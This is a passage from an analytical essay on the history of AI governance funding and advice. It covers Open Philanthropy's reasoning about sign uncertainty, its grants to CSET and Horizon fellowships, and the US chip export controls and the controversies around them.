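Flynn's advice was close to what 80,000 Hours was already telling its readers. He recommended the charity's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which Brundage had written while at FHI. The guide listed advocacy as one of four main roles, alongside research, work in government or industry, and recruitment. But Brundage thought research would probably create more long-term value for the time being, because there were few good proposals to promote. He thought advocacy might "eventually be critical" if a solution needed the support of many groups.

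Brundage sounded more impatient than Flynn. He wanted answers urgently because solutions could take a long time to implement, because some questions are easier to settle before people have fixed opinions and interests to defend, and because he could not rule out sudden advances in AI. All three are reasons to hurry the research, but the first two are also reasons to begin political work before the research is complete. Brundage estimated that less than 10 per cent of work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems. The rest concerned topics such as drones and driverless cars. He recommended that work chiefly as a way to gain experience and credibility.

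The advice had changed little by late 2021. 80,000 Hours was telling people to spend their first few years in AI policy learning how government worked, meeting people in the field and doing research, rather than pressing for a specific proposal. It had adopted Flynn's term for the research the field needed most. It also warned newcomers that they could easily make things worse by accident, and referred them to the unilateralist's curse, which Sandberg, Bostrom and Douglas had described in 2016.

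To see how the curse works, suppose ten researchers are each deciding whether to urge a minister to adopt an AI law that would in fact do harm. Each has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good law. If they all act on their own judgement, the chance that at least one goes to the minister is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. With thirty researchers, it is about 96 per cent. If the original ten vote instead, and go ahead only if at least six are in favour, the chance falls to about 1 in 7,000.

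That last figure depends on the researchers making their mistakes independently. People who read the same few authors and ask the same few colleagues for advice tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among them is much less reliable. Deferring to a consensus also works badly if people reached it by deferring to others.

Requiring everyone to agree has the opposite fault. If each of the ten has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking a good law harmful, and any one of them can stop it, they will block it 65 per cent of the time.

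How far the curse applies also depends on whether one person can cause the harm alone. Someone who alarms a head of state might, but a junior policy adviser with a bad idea for a liability law cannot, because ministers, legislators and industry lobbyists all have a chance to stop it. The curse therefore gives some support to the race claim but much less to a general rule against proposing laws. Young people starting out in government had a more practical reason to be cautious, since they did not yet know much.

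### Flynn's later career

About three years after the post appeared, a reader asked Flynn whether the questions had become clearer and whether there were more ways to work on AI policy. The copy on the EA Forum is now marked "No longer endorsed", without a date or a reason. Flynn might have changed his mind about waiting, or just thought his 2017 advice was out of date.

Flynn's career closely followed the post's advice. According to Brookings' *Carrick Flynn*, he was the founding assistant director of the Centre for the Governance of AI and then a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. In 2017 he had listed electoral politics among the useful paths and recommended trying for influential government positions even when the odds were poor.

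In 2022 Flynn himself ran for Congress, in the Democratic primary for Oregon's new sixth district. Protect Our Future, a political action committee funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, spent more than $10 million supporting him. Flynn came second in May with about 18 per cent of the vote, roughly half the share of the winner, Andrea Salinas. He had campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics, so his defeat is very weak evidence about whether voters wanted laws on AI.

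## Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding research before policy goals

Open Philanthropy had to decide whom to fund while the questions Flynn had raised were still unanswered. Luke Muehlhauser, who had asked in 2013 whether elites would cope with AI, by then ran its AI governance grants. In late 2020 he explained on its website why it backed so few policy goals, and several months later he gave his personal views to readers familiar with effective altruism. Like Flynn, he thought most policy proposals were premature, but he based his argument on the return on donations.

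### Two goals that might help or harm

In his post for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser gave two examples of intermediate goals that he could not judge.

One possible policy goal was tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe. This might make a catastrophe less likely, but it might also give an advantage to developers in states that usually have lower safety standards and cooperate less. A law that made every American laboratory safer could therefore still make the world more dangerous. This would happen only if developers elsewhere were close enough behind to benefit from the delay and their governments did not pass similar rules.

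The other was faster AI progress. Muehlhauser thought it might help because economic growth can make politics less of a fight over fixed shares. It might also do harm by leaving people less time to develop and test the technical methods and institutions that transformative AI would require.

Sign uncertainty differs from ordinary doubt about whether a campaign will succeed, because a successful campaign for a bad law makes things worse, while a failed campaign for a good one only wastes the donor's money. Muehlhauser said he encountered the problem more often in AI governance than in some of the funder's other work, such as its grants for technical alignment research.

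### The arithmetic of a grant that might do harm

In a footnote, Muehlhauser illustrated how a risk of harm reduces a grant's expected value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. Now suppose there is also a 20 per cent chance that the grant does 100 units of harm, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that it achieves nothing. The expected value halves to 40 − 20 = 20 units, and the cost per unit doubles to $50,000, even though the grant is still twice as likely to do good as to do harm.

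The table adds two cases to Muehlhauser's, with a 15 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of harm.

| Chance of 100 units of benefit | Chance of 100 units of harm | Chance of no effect | Expected units | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 60% | 40 | $25,000 |
| 40% | 15% | 45% | 25 | $40,000 |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 20 | $50,000 |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 | – |

When the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, the expected value is zero if they are equally likely. If the harm would be twice as large as the benefit, a 20 per cent chance of harm would cancel out a 40 per cent chance of benefit.

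Open Philanthropy could turn down a policy campaign that it expected, on balance, to do good, because it wants a certain amount of expected benefit for each dollar. In 2020 it was still deciding how much to require of its longtermist grants. If it would spend no more than $40,000 per unit of expected benefit, it could accept at most a 15 per cent chance of harm, and it would have to reject Muehlhauser's riskier grant.

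The same numbers help explain why a funder might pay for research first. A grant that is equally likely to help or harm is worth nothing on average. But if a study could reveal the result in advance, the funder would make the grant only when it was going to help, and could expect to gain 40 units. Research is therefore most valuable when the funder is least sure whether the grant would help or harm, if the research can find the answer. A study with a 1 in 10 chance of doing so would be worth only four units, and less if the opportunity to pass a law disappeared in the meantime.

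The calculation also assumes that declining the grant has a value of zero, which is true only if every outcome is measured against what would have happened without the grant. Measuring from the present can be badly misleading because other people keep lobbying. Suppose that without the grant, companies will obtain a law that leaves the public 30 units worse off than today. If the grant would prevent this, and its possible results average zero when measured from today, making the grant is 30 units better than declining it, although measuring from the present would give it no value.

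AI will progress at some speed whether or not a foundation has an opinion about it. Being unsure whether faster or slower progress would be better is not evidence that the current speed is about right.

Declining can also be worth more than zero, since it leaves $1 million for something else. But people who work on a modest bill learn how legislatures operate, even if the bill fails. Muehlhauser wrote that he was not suggesting anything different from normal cost-benefit analysis. A full analysis would count all these effects, but his short example leaves them out, which can make inaction look safer than it is.

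### What the money paid for

Muehlhauser's list of grants gives a rough guess at the percentage of each grant that supported AI governance. He put 22 of the 37 above 90 per cent, including 14 of the 17 from 2020 but only eight of the 20 earlier ones. The eleven he put below 35 per cent went to FHI, 80,000 Hours, the Future of Life Institute and Oxford University. The grants varied greatly in size, so these counts show what kinds of work the funder chose but not how it divided its money.

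Many of the grants supported individual researchers. Robin Hanson received support at George Mason University in 2016, and Allan Dafoe at Yale in 2017 and at FHI in 2018. CNAS received two grants for work by Richard Danzig, who had written about managing AI competition without catastrophic accidents, and two for Paul Scharre, who wrote about the same problem. Other grants funded scholarships and the new centre at Georgetown.

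Open Philanthropy made three grants to the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank that ran seminars on AI for congressional staff, executive branch officials and some members of Congress. Muehlhauser listed the seminars among the work he had found helpful. Funding them suggests that Open Philanthropy did not object to officials learning about AI. But it was also uncertain whether the seminars would do good or harm, because a well-briefed official might decide to race to develop AI.

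Muehlhauser accepted some of this uncertainty. He suspected that each piece of work on his list had improved the odds of a good outcome, but presumably only very slightly, and typically with some doubt about whether it had helped or harmed. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to support some work that might do harm. It seems to have tolerated more doubt about research and education than about legislation, which is reasonable if mistakes in legislation do more damage.

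The 2017 grant to OpenAI is harder to reconcile with this caution, because funding a laboratory that builds AI may well speed up AI development. Muehlhauser could not tell whether that would be good or bad. He guessed that between 35 and 90 per cent of the grant supported AI governance, and it also supported work on alignment.

Open Philanthropy was willing to fund advocacy on other subjects. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Open Philanthropy was the earliest major funder of the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which campaigns for more housing. In the early and mid-2010s many academics already believed that zoning restrictions raised the cost of housing, but almost nobody was organising to change the law. Open Philanthropy therefore funded groups to do so, and it credits them with leading the campaigns for major reforms in New York and California.

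This comparison supports Muehlhauser's explanation, since Open Philanthropy paid for campaigns when it thought it knew which laws would help. But AI and housing also differ in how much harm a mistake could do, since a bad zoning reform affects one city or state, while Muehlhauser worried about laws that might affect the whole world's chances of survival.

### Three bottlenecks

Muehlhauser wrote in 2021 that Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good grants in AI governance, and had spent money more slowly than it wanted to. He blamed three bottlenecks.

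One reason was a shortage of people. He estimated that only a few thousand people in the world would call themselves primarily longtermist, and that far fewer had both the skills and the interest to work on AI governance. Most of the money had therefore gone to people who, as far as he knew, did not share the funder's outlook and may never have heard of longtermism.

Such people could still have worked towards useful policies if the funder had known which ones to request, but it did not. This lack of strategic clarity was the second bottleneck. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours in the previous few years discussing possible goals with other experienced people in the field and found very little consensus about which would do more good than harm. They did not even agree whether slower AI progress would be safer. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps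 because more people had joined the discussion.

The third bottleneck was that outsiders could not easily do the research that might provide this clarity. It was hard to define a project so that someone without a longtermist perspective would approach it in the right way. In a minority of cases, the research might also be hazardous, which added to the difficulty.

These bottlenecks meant that Open Philanthropy could not pay many outsiders to pursue policy goals, because it had few to offer, and could not easily pay them to find better ones, because it did not know how to describe the work. People who might have managed without a description were scarce, and Muehlhauser cautioned that several of them, himself included, had tried for years without clearly making much progress. This is a serious problem for a plan that puts research first because, by the arithmetic above, research with little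 chance of success is worth little even when the question is important.

He took the disagreement as a sign that the questions were hard to settle with evidence, though he did not think Open Philanthropy needed everyone to agree before it acted. He said people working on pandemics had found it easier to decide on goals.

### Neglected or intractable?

A commenter who had helped governments make long-term decisions was surprised to hear that several people had tried to work on intermediate policy goals and found it very hard. The commenter thought that almost nobody had attempted this work and that it was probably fairly tractable. The commenter expected serious work to have produced published lists of options, scenario exercises and attempts to build a consensus, but had seen very little of this. People at several of the field's main organisations, including GovAI and the Future of Life Institute,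 had also told the commenter that this research was not happening or was somebody else's job.

The commenter's example of a goal that seemed safe was that the people with influence over AI should be well equipped to make good decisions when they have to. This goal led to specific policies, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI systems, or results-based regulation designed by experts.

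Muehlhauser agreed that little of this work was going on at any one time. But he said people had done a fair amount of it privately over the years, and that it had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already agree with its conclusions. There was no consensus even on making government better informed about AI, although some critics of that goal thought it unimportant rather than harmful.

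This reply weakens the claim that nobody had tried, but outsiders can't use it to judge how good the attempts were. Private work may fail to persuade because the question is hard, or because the work is poor and too few people have criticised it. The commenter still wanted to see more of it in public. Muehlhauser's last concession also matters, because a policy that is merely unimportant has no sign uncertainty. Lobbying for it might be a poor use of money but would be unlikely to cause a disaster.

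### Preparing for an "AI crunch time"

Since nobody knew what to lobby for, Muehlhauser advised longtermists to build skills and a reputation to use later. They might aim to be influential during an "AI crunch time", a period of one to 20 years in which people would make the decisions that mattered most for transformative AI. If such a period came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to 15 years. He expected many of the decisions to be made by technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, and by technology companies with access to very large amounts of computing power. A few semiconductor firms might also matter.

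He thought that experience in government or an AI company would also make people better at strategy, and he recommended that most people get some, ideally in both, before attempting ambitious research on which goals to pursue. This improved on Flynn's advice because it partly answered the objection that outsiders cannot work out how institutions behave by reasoning about them.

The value of the advice depended heavily on when the crunch began. Someone who started a career in 2021 would have nearly 40 years to become influential if the crunch began in 2060, but only four if it began in 2025. Four years is enough to become a useful adviser but rarely enough to rise to running an agency. Muehlhauser warned that many of the most important decisions might come before the crunch, which is another reason not to leave all political work until later.

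### The survey of October and November 2022

Open Philanthropy also paid others to look for strategic clarity. It recommended a $612,185 contract with the think tank Rethink Priorities for AI governance research that might inform its own grants, and commissioned the think tank to survey the field. MichaelA and MaxRa sent the survey to 229 people they had reason to consider knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 (about 47 per cent) responded (*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, 2023).

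The survey asked respondents how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, and which other goals they would suggest. The goals were more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular project. Respondents also described their "theory of victory", a high-level plan for how humanity could get through the arrival of transformative AI safely. They estimated when transformative AI would arrive and how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe.

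Rethink Priorities left the scores for the 53 goals out of its announcement. At first, people had to request access to a folder containing a summary and were expected to follow a policy on sharing what they read. One reader asked why the findings were not in the post. In July 2023, one of the survey's creators opened the folder to anyone with the link, though the sharing policy still applied. He did so partly because his view of the risks and benefits had changed and partly because the folder had reached its limit on individual users.

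The public account therefore does not show which goals had wide support, which divided people, or whether the field disagreed as much as Muehlhauser had claimed. The restrictions also prevented legislators and critics of Open Philanthropy from citing the survey as evidence that experts supported a particular policy.

Even a full set of scores would need careful interpretation. Mixed scores might mean that half the respondents thought a goal was dangerous, or that half thought it was a waste of money, and only the first is sign uncertainty. A goal with high scores could still be a mistake, especially because the survey was aimed at people in a small field who had probably read much of the same work.

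The survey also soon became outdated. According to a Rethink Priorities post on LessWrong, one of its creators later wrote that they had conducted it before ChatGPT and other developments that "majorly changed the landscape", and that readers might notice some odd omissions. He still thought it was a good overview for people who knew the basics, and two training programmes put it on their reading lists.

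A few months later, a different survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023), found wide agreement on what AGI laboratories should do. Researchers invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to judge 50 statements, and 51 responded. On average, respondents agreed with every statement. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reported overwhelming support for assessing risks before releasing a system, testing it for dangerous abilities and letting outsiders audit it.

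The survey suggests that advocates could find policy goals without first settling whether AI development should speed up or slow down. They could start with precautions that most experts already want and ask how to make companies adopt them. This does not refute Muehlhauser, because it is easier to agree that a company should test its products than to agree on which law would make it do so. A company can also abandon a practice that turns out badly more easily than a legislature can repeal a law. The survey came after ChatGPT, so it cannot show that advocates would have found the same agreement in 2020.

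### Twelve ideas for American policy

On 17 April 2023, Muehlhauser published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, a list of policies that he thought would improve the odds of a good outcome. In it, he recalled his earlier statement about how hard it was to choose intermediate goals and added that "much has changed since then".

Several of the ideas were ways to control computing power. Training the most capable AI systems takes large numbers of advanced chips, which a government can count. He proposed that the United States track these chips and require a licence to bring many of them together, to make it harder to train a dangerous system in secret. Developers would need another licence to build "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Chips would have security features that could help officials check compliance, and large computing centres would be able to shut down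 quickly in an emergency.

Licensed developers would have to protect their models from theft and submit them to safety tests, some by an independent auditor. They would also have to report certain accidents and near misses. He wanted clearer rules on when developers are liable for harm, limits on the export of frontier models, and an antitrust exemption so that companies could cooperate on safety. The remaining two ideas were government funding for particular kinds of safety research and for defensive information security.

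Muehlhauser cautioned that the proposals on his list were his own tentative opinions, not Open Philanthropy's. He wrote that none had received enough scrutiny, that none was detailed enough to implement immediately as far as he knew, and that any of them might do more harm than good. He also disclosed that he sat on the board of Anthropic, a company his proposals would regulate, though he held no shares in it and received no pay from it.

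He was still unsure whether some policies would help or harm. A year earlier he had weakly favoured American subsidies for making semiconductors, but by 2023 he weakly expected them to do harm, partly because they might bring transformative AI sooner. He said that more analysis could change his mind again. He left out a national research cloud for a similar reason. He thought the world needed global regulation but had not seen a proposal that seemed both feasible and effective, so he suggested that the United States act first and then persuade other countries to join.

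He also thought it was more important to be able to slow AI during the most dangerous period than to slow it immediately. Chip tracking and emergency shutdowns give a government that ability without requiring anyone to decide in advance when to use it. This is a sensible response to sign uncertainty, because the ability can be useful even to someone unsure whether slowing down is right today. The objection about incompetence remains, because the government would still have to use the power well.

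Muehlhauser did not explain how much of the change came from research and how much from events. He said that experts had begun to draft details for most of the ideas, a sign of progress. He also said that people had been asking him for such ideas after recent advances in AI, and that the political landscape sometimes shifts rapidly. The list of goals he published in 2023 came with a statement of his uncertainty, which in 2020 had been his reason for not having a list. This suggests that he had become better informed and also more willing to act on uncertain evidence.

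The next day he added a paragraph saying that the United States generally over-regulates and that most people underrate the benefits of innovation. But he thought regulation was justified when half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. He also invited readers to contact him if they wanted to develop or advocate any of the ideas.

### The funder's position in 2025 and 2026

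By 2025 Open Philanthropy was asking for policy proposals, a considerable change from 2020. Its *Request for proposals* sought work that would develop government policies "in enough detail that they can be debated and implemented by policymakers". It also invited proposals on law, international governance and rules for AI companies.

Parts of the request still reflected the older approach. Improving strategic clarity remained one of its aims, and applicants had to show that they understood how their projects might do harm. The examples of work it might support included legal research, fellowships, conferences and databases of accidents, but no campaign to pass a particular law.

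In March 2026 Alexander Berger, chief executive of Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, wrote that a lack of talent and strategic clarity had held back the funder's AI work "at first". The funder still had no single theory of how to make AI go well, so it spread its money across work that seemed good in many possible futures. Berger also admitted that people who expected AGI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. The funder had begun planning for the possibility that little time remained, which would make it riskier to wait for clearer answers.

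Others also still doubted the effects of particular policies. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh wrote that some proposals look great at first but fail when one traces their effects through a detailed scenario. In 2017, Ben Garfinkel had hoped for a similar test. Marsh called near-term AI policy confusing but made two recommendations.

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving put Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, in charge of its American AI policy work and its government relations. Muehlhauser, who had helped recruit him, kept responsibility for international policy. In Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Watney said philanthropy should make sure there were "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" and thoughtful people to debate them. Muehlhauser had wanted much the same in 2020, but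 Watney was also hiring "policy entrepreneurs" to work on American AI policy.

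## Placing experts in government instead of lobbying

Open Philanthropy was trying to influence government well before it asked anyone for detailed policies. It paid for research centres that would give officials neutral advice, and for programmes that trained people and helped them into government jobs, so that when the important decisions about AI came, some officials would understand the subject and others could consult people who did. Flynn had given individuals similar career advice in 2017, but Open Philanthropy could pay to train and place people on a much larger scale.

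Placing experts in government seemed safer to people who worried that they couldn't tell whether a policy would help or harm. A donor who campaigns for licensing AI developers has to decide now whether licensing would do good, but one who trains an adviser can leave that question for her to answer years later, with better evidence. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*, Muehlhauser's theory in 2019, which he called "hopefully, properly humble", was that things would probably go better if Open Philanthropy funded great people.

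But an adviser works on whatever her superiors care about, not just the decision her donor had in mind. Her expertise makes their policies more effective, including any that turn out to be harmful. The donor has only postponed the uncertainty, and by the time it matters he has no control over what she does.

### A think tank for national security officials

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It was the funder's largest AI grant so far. Jason Matheny, the former head of IARPA, came up with the idea and became CSET's first director. Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant, said that he and his colleagues had noticed a lot of demand in Washington for advice about AI.

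Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the full reasoning. Open Philanthropy expected more calls for government action if AI kept advancing quickly, and thought the effects would depend on details nobody could yet foresee. It also agreed with Richard Danzig that national security officials often mistake technological superiority for security. A country with better technology can still have accidents, and its pursuit of superiority can start an arms race. Open Philanthropy hoped that well-advised officials would take these dangers seriously.

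Open Philanthropy listed several ways its grant to CSET could go wrong. People understood AI's risks so poorly that it might be too early to give useful advice. CSET might also draw attention to AI and so lead to premature, harmful regulation, though Open Philanthropy trusted CSET's staff to communicate carefully. It did not mention the possibility that CSET's advice would intensify competition with China. This omission was strange, since CSET planned to track technology in countries of interest to American policymakers, and one of its founding analysts had been the CIA's main specialist in open-source intelligence on Chinese science and technology.

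CSET grew quickly. By 2021 it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports, according to CSET, and the White House and a Senate committee had cited its research. Former staff were working at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. The Hewlett Foundation had contributed $2 million for work on AI and cybersecurity, but Open Philanthropy remained the main funder. It added $8 million in January 2021. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records another $38.9 million that August, which brought Open Philanthropy's total to about $102 million.

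Open Philanthropy said in 2019 that it would need to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny, the center's director, left. He soon left for the Biden administration, but Open Philanthropy kept funding CSET. One of CSET's stated goals was to prepare staff for important government jobs, so his move to the White House was also a sign that the plan was working.

### From a policy brief to export controls

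The clearest example of how CSET's staff used their influence is the American policy on selling chips to China. The factories that make chips for advanced AI need equipment, materials and software that only the United States and a few allies produce. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a policy brief for CSET, Saif Khan (2021) proposed that these countries refuse to sell China the most advanced equipment. China could make small quantities of chips that were six years behind the best, and was spending $15 billion a year to catch up. Without the equipment, it would have to go on importing its best chips, and the exporting countries could withhold them from dangerous or abusive uses, such as military AI and surveillance.

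Khan would have broadly permitted chip sales for peaceful commercial purposes, and he advised against acting alone when other countries could supply the same goods. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration went further, restricting chipmaking equipment and also setting a presumption against licensing sales of high-performance AI chips to China. The presumption cut off much of Nvidia's ordinary business there. The administration acted before Japan and the Netherlands, which have large equipment makers of their own, agreed to join. Both agreed by the end of January 2023.

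The connection between CSET's staff and this policy is well documented. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. It reports that Khan, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra had co-authored CSET reports calling for tighter controls and had joined the administration by 2021, as had Matheny. The group was told to start work on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition. Several former officials named Chhabra as a key architect of the policy, and Khan helped design it. Khan may have changed his mind since writing the brief, or given way to colleagues who wanted a broader ban.

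Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, named CSET as one of the two most influential outside institutions on the subject. The other was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and which recommended export controls in 2021. Matheny had been one of its commissioners.

The claim that the controls would not have happened without CSET is only an inference. The first Trump administration had already blacklisted the Chinese company Huawei in 2019. In 2020 it used an obscure rule to restrict foreign-made goods that depended on American technology, and it pressed the Netherlands to withhold its best chipmaking machines. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, backed the new controls, and Biden told his team to "go for the jugular" in the broader economic contest. Other advisers would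 quite possibly have produced something similar, though perhaps later or with less technical skill.

There is also no evidence that Open Philanthropy asked for the controls. Three weeks before they came out, Sullivan said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as semiconductors. Open Philanthropy had hoped CSET would make officials question attitudes like this one.

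### A success or a step towards rivalry?

People worried about AI had some reason to welcome the controls. If China has fewer chips, American developers have less reason to hurry, and governments have more time to agree on rules. Several of Muehlhauser's 2023 proposals also depended on a government being able to restrict access to computing power, and the controls showed that this was possible. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told legislators that China would make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed.

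The controls have also had gaps. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was already making fairly advanced chips in July 2022, and American officials expected it to shut down or cut back sharply once it lost access to spare parts and maintenance. According to an interview in The Wire China, SMIC kept its factory running and improved its technology. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, which the Commerce Department banned a year later, and smugglers brought other chips into China.

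*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares this with CoCom, the West's Cold War system of controls on technology exports to the Soviet bloc. Such a system tends to expand, which makes it harder to enforce and gives its members more reason to defect. CoCom did not stop the Soviet Union from getting key technologies.

The controls increased hostility. China responded by restricting American access to a growing list of critical minerals and rare earths. In *'An Act of War'* (Palmer, 2023), Emily Kilcrease, a former American trade official, acknowledged that the United States had picked technologies in which China "should not advance", and that these would also power future economic growth.

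In Armstrong et al.'s race model, a longer lead lowers the risk of disaster, but more enmity raises it. Nobody knows which effect of the controls is larger, and the controls do not require American companies to use any of their lead to take precautions. By funding experts, Open Philanthropy contributed to a major policy that is just as hard to judge as the laws it had hesitated to back.

### The fellowships

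Open Philanthropy also helped people enter government for the first time. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for a group of fellows in what was then the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. The consultants who ran the programme turned it into an independent charity, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Its co-founder and executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, had worked at CSET. Under a 1970 law, a non-profit can pay the salaries of fellows who work in Congress or a federal agency.

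By October 2023 more than a dozen Horizon fellows were working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In late 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon had also placed fellows at the White House and the departments of Defense and Commerce. Many fellows received permanent job offers when their placements ended. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

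Some of the fellows worked on export controls. In a profile, Horizon credited one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee with "supporting export controls". Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Horizon said it takes no policy positions and that host offices decide what fellows work on. A source close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of export controls and effective altruism.

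### Politico's investigation

An October 2023 Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), reported that Horizon fellows worked for all three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation. Two worked on AI and one on biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require licenses for advanced AI, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI.

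Critics told Bordelon that this was a conflict of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Muehlhauser sat on its board, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a licensing law would entrench these companies because few others could afford to comply. She and others thought that talk of extinction would distract Congress from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation.

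David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy and the AI companies, and he called for full disclosure. Fortune (2023) went further, saying in its summary that the funder was "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, denied that it had played an active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He said money did not motivate the funder or its grantees, and that rules for the most advanced models would burden large companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Zwetsloot said the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. RAND and CSET said donors did not control their findings.

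The financial charge is weak as an account of motives. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had publicly opposed licensing that June because it looked like "picking winners". Raji could still be right about the effect of a licensing law.

"Covertly" is too strong a word for the fellowship, because Horizon listed its fellows on its website and Bordelon used that list. But he also found a document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It added that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect a particular worldview. The document suggests that the funder wanted people who already cared about these risks, though this falls short of a test of belief.

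Bordelon's best evidence of secrecy concerned Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, where Matheny was by then chief executive. In April 2023 Alstott sent a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND explained that the plan was not final. RAND had received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy that month to study risks from advanced AI, but said the money did not affect its recommendations.

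### Is placing staff political?

Alstott's plan was advocacy, because he was trying to get Congress to adopt a stated policy. Matheny also recommended licensing to a House committee. Horizon fellowships are different because nobody at Horizon tells fellows what to recommend, and the fellows' bosses can ignore their advice.

Placing experts in government can still affect policy through the subjects they raise. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written a White House document on AI and civil rights, told Bordelon that Congress has very little attention to spare for technology. If he is right, staff who mainly know about catastrophic risk may crowd out other concerns even if they propose no laws. RAND's spokesman replied that analysts can discuss several kinds of risk at once, which is true but does not address the limits on legislators' attention.

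Zwetsloot defended the programme by arguing that Congress needs expert staff so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower it. He would have preferred permanent government employees to fellows. This is a good reason to have such a programme, but in giving it he also conceded that who advises a senator affects how much power companies have.

Placing staff therefore has political effects, even when the fellows are scrupulously fair. It also risks the reputation that the community avoided politics partly to protect. People know what an open lobbyist wants and can allow for it, but a neutral adviser relies on trust, which a reporter can damage just by describing who pays the adviser.

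### Neutral experts after 2023

Anton Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025) that expert briefings had worked mainly because politicians knew so little about AI. In 2023 politicians were happy to admit this, and safety advocates could explain the technology to them and include a warning about its risks. Leicht's main example was the British prime minister Rishi Sunak, who met prominent advocates repeatedly before founding the UK's AI Safety Institute and hosting an international summit.

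Leicht thought few politicians still wanted a basic briefing, because they had learned something about AI and believed they had learned even more. He also thought the experts had acquired reputations. An aide could quickly find out which side someone had taken on SB 1047, a contested California bill on AI safety, and many Republicans regarded AI safety as a Biden-era excuse for regulation. Advisers now had to compete like other advocates, and Leicht thought they lacked the means. Safety rules polled well, but voters did not rank them as a priority and neither party had adopted them as its cause. He blamed this partly on effective altruism's early decision to be an elite movement.

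One of his readers compared the situation with the 1950s debate over banning nuclear tests. Scientists who favoured a ban relied on their standing as experts, which helped them less once equally qualified scientists such as Edward Teller disagreed in public.

Politicians had begun to change their views on regulating AI before Trump returned to office. Representative Ted Lieu said in 2023 that advanced AI had him "freaked out", and he called for regulation. A year later, Politico reported in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* that he wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. By then, IBM and Meta were leading a well-funded lobbying campaign against strict rules. Lieu's question was reasonable, and an expert could have tried to answer it. His case is therefore better evidence that general warnings had stopped persuading politicians than that expertise had.

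The second Trump administration then removed many of the experts. In April 2025 Trump fired David Feith, his own appointee as head of technology on the National Security Council, and later closed the whole directorate, which had played a key role in designing the chip controls. The State Department closed its office for emerging technology in July. According to The Wire China, the Commerce Department's export control bureau lost at least 30 per cent of the staff who worked on policy and licences. "Imagine trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists," one former official said. (The State Department said its reorganisation had streamlined decisions without losing core capabilities.)

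Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could now appeal directly to the president. In August 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China a chip that it had banned months earlier, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Most of the Biden controls remained in force, even after many of the people who wrote them had left. But experts in lower positions could do little about exceptions that Trump negotiated himself.

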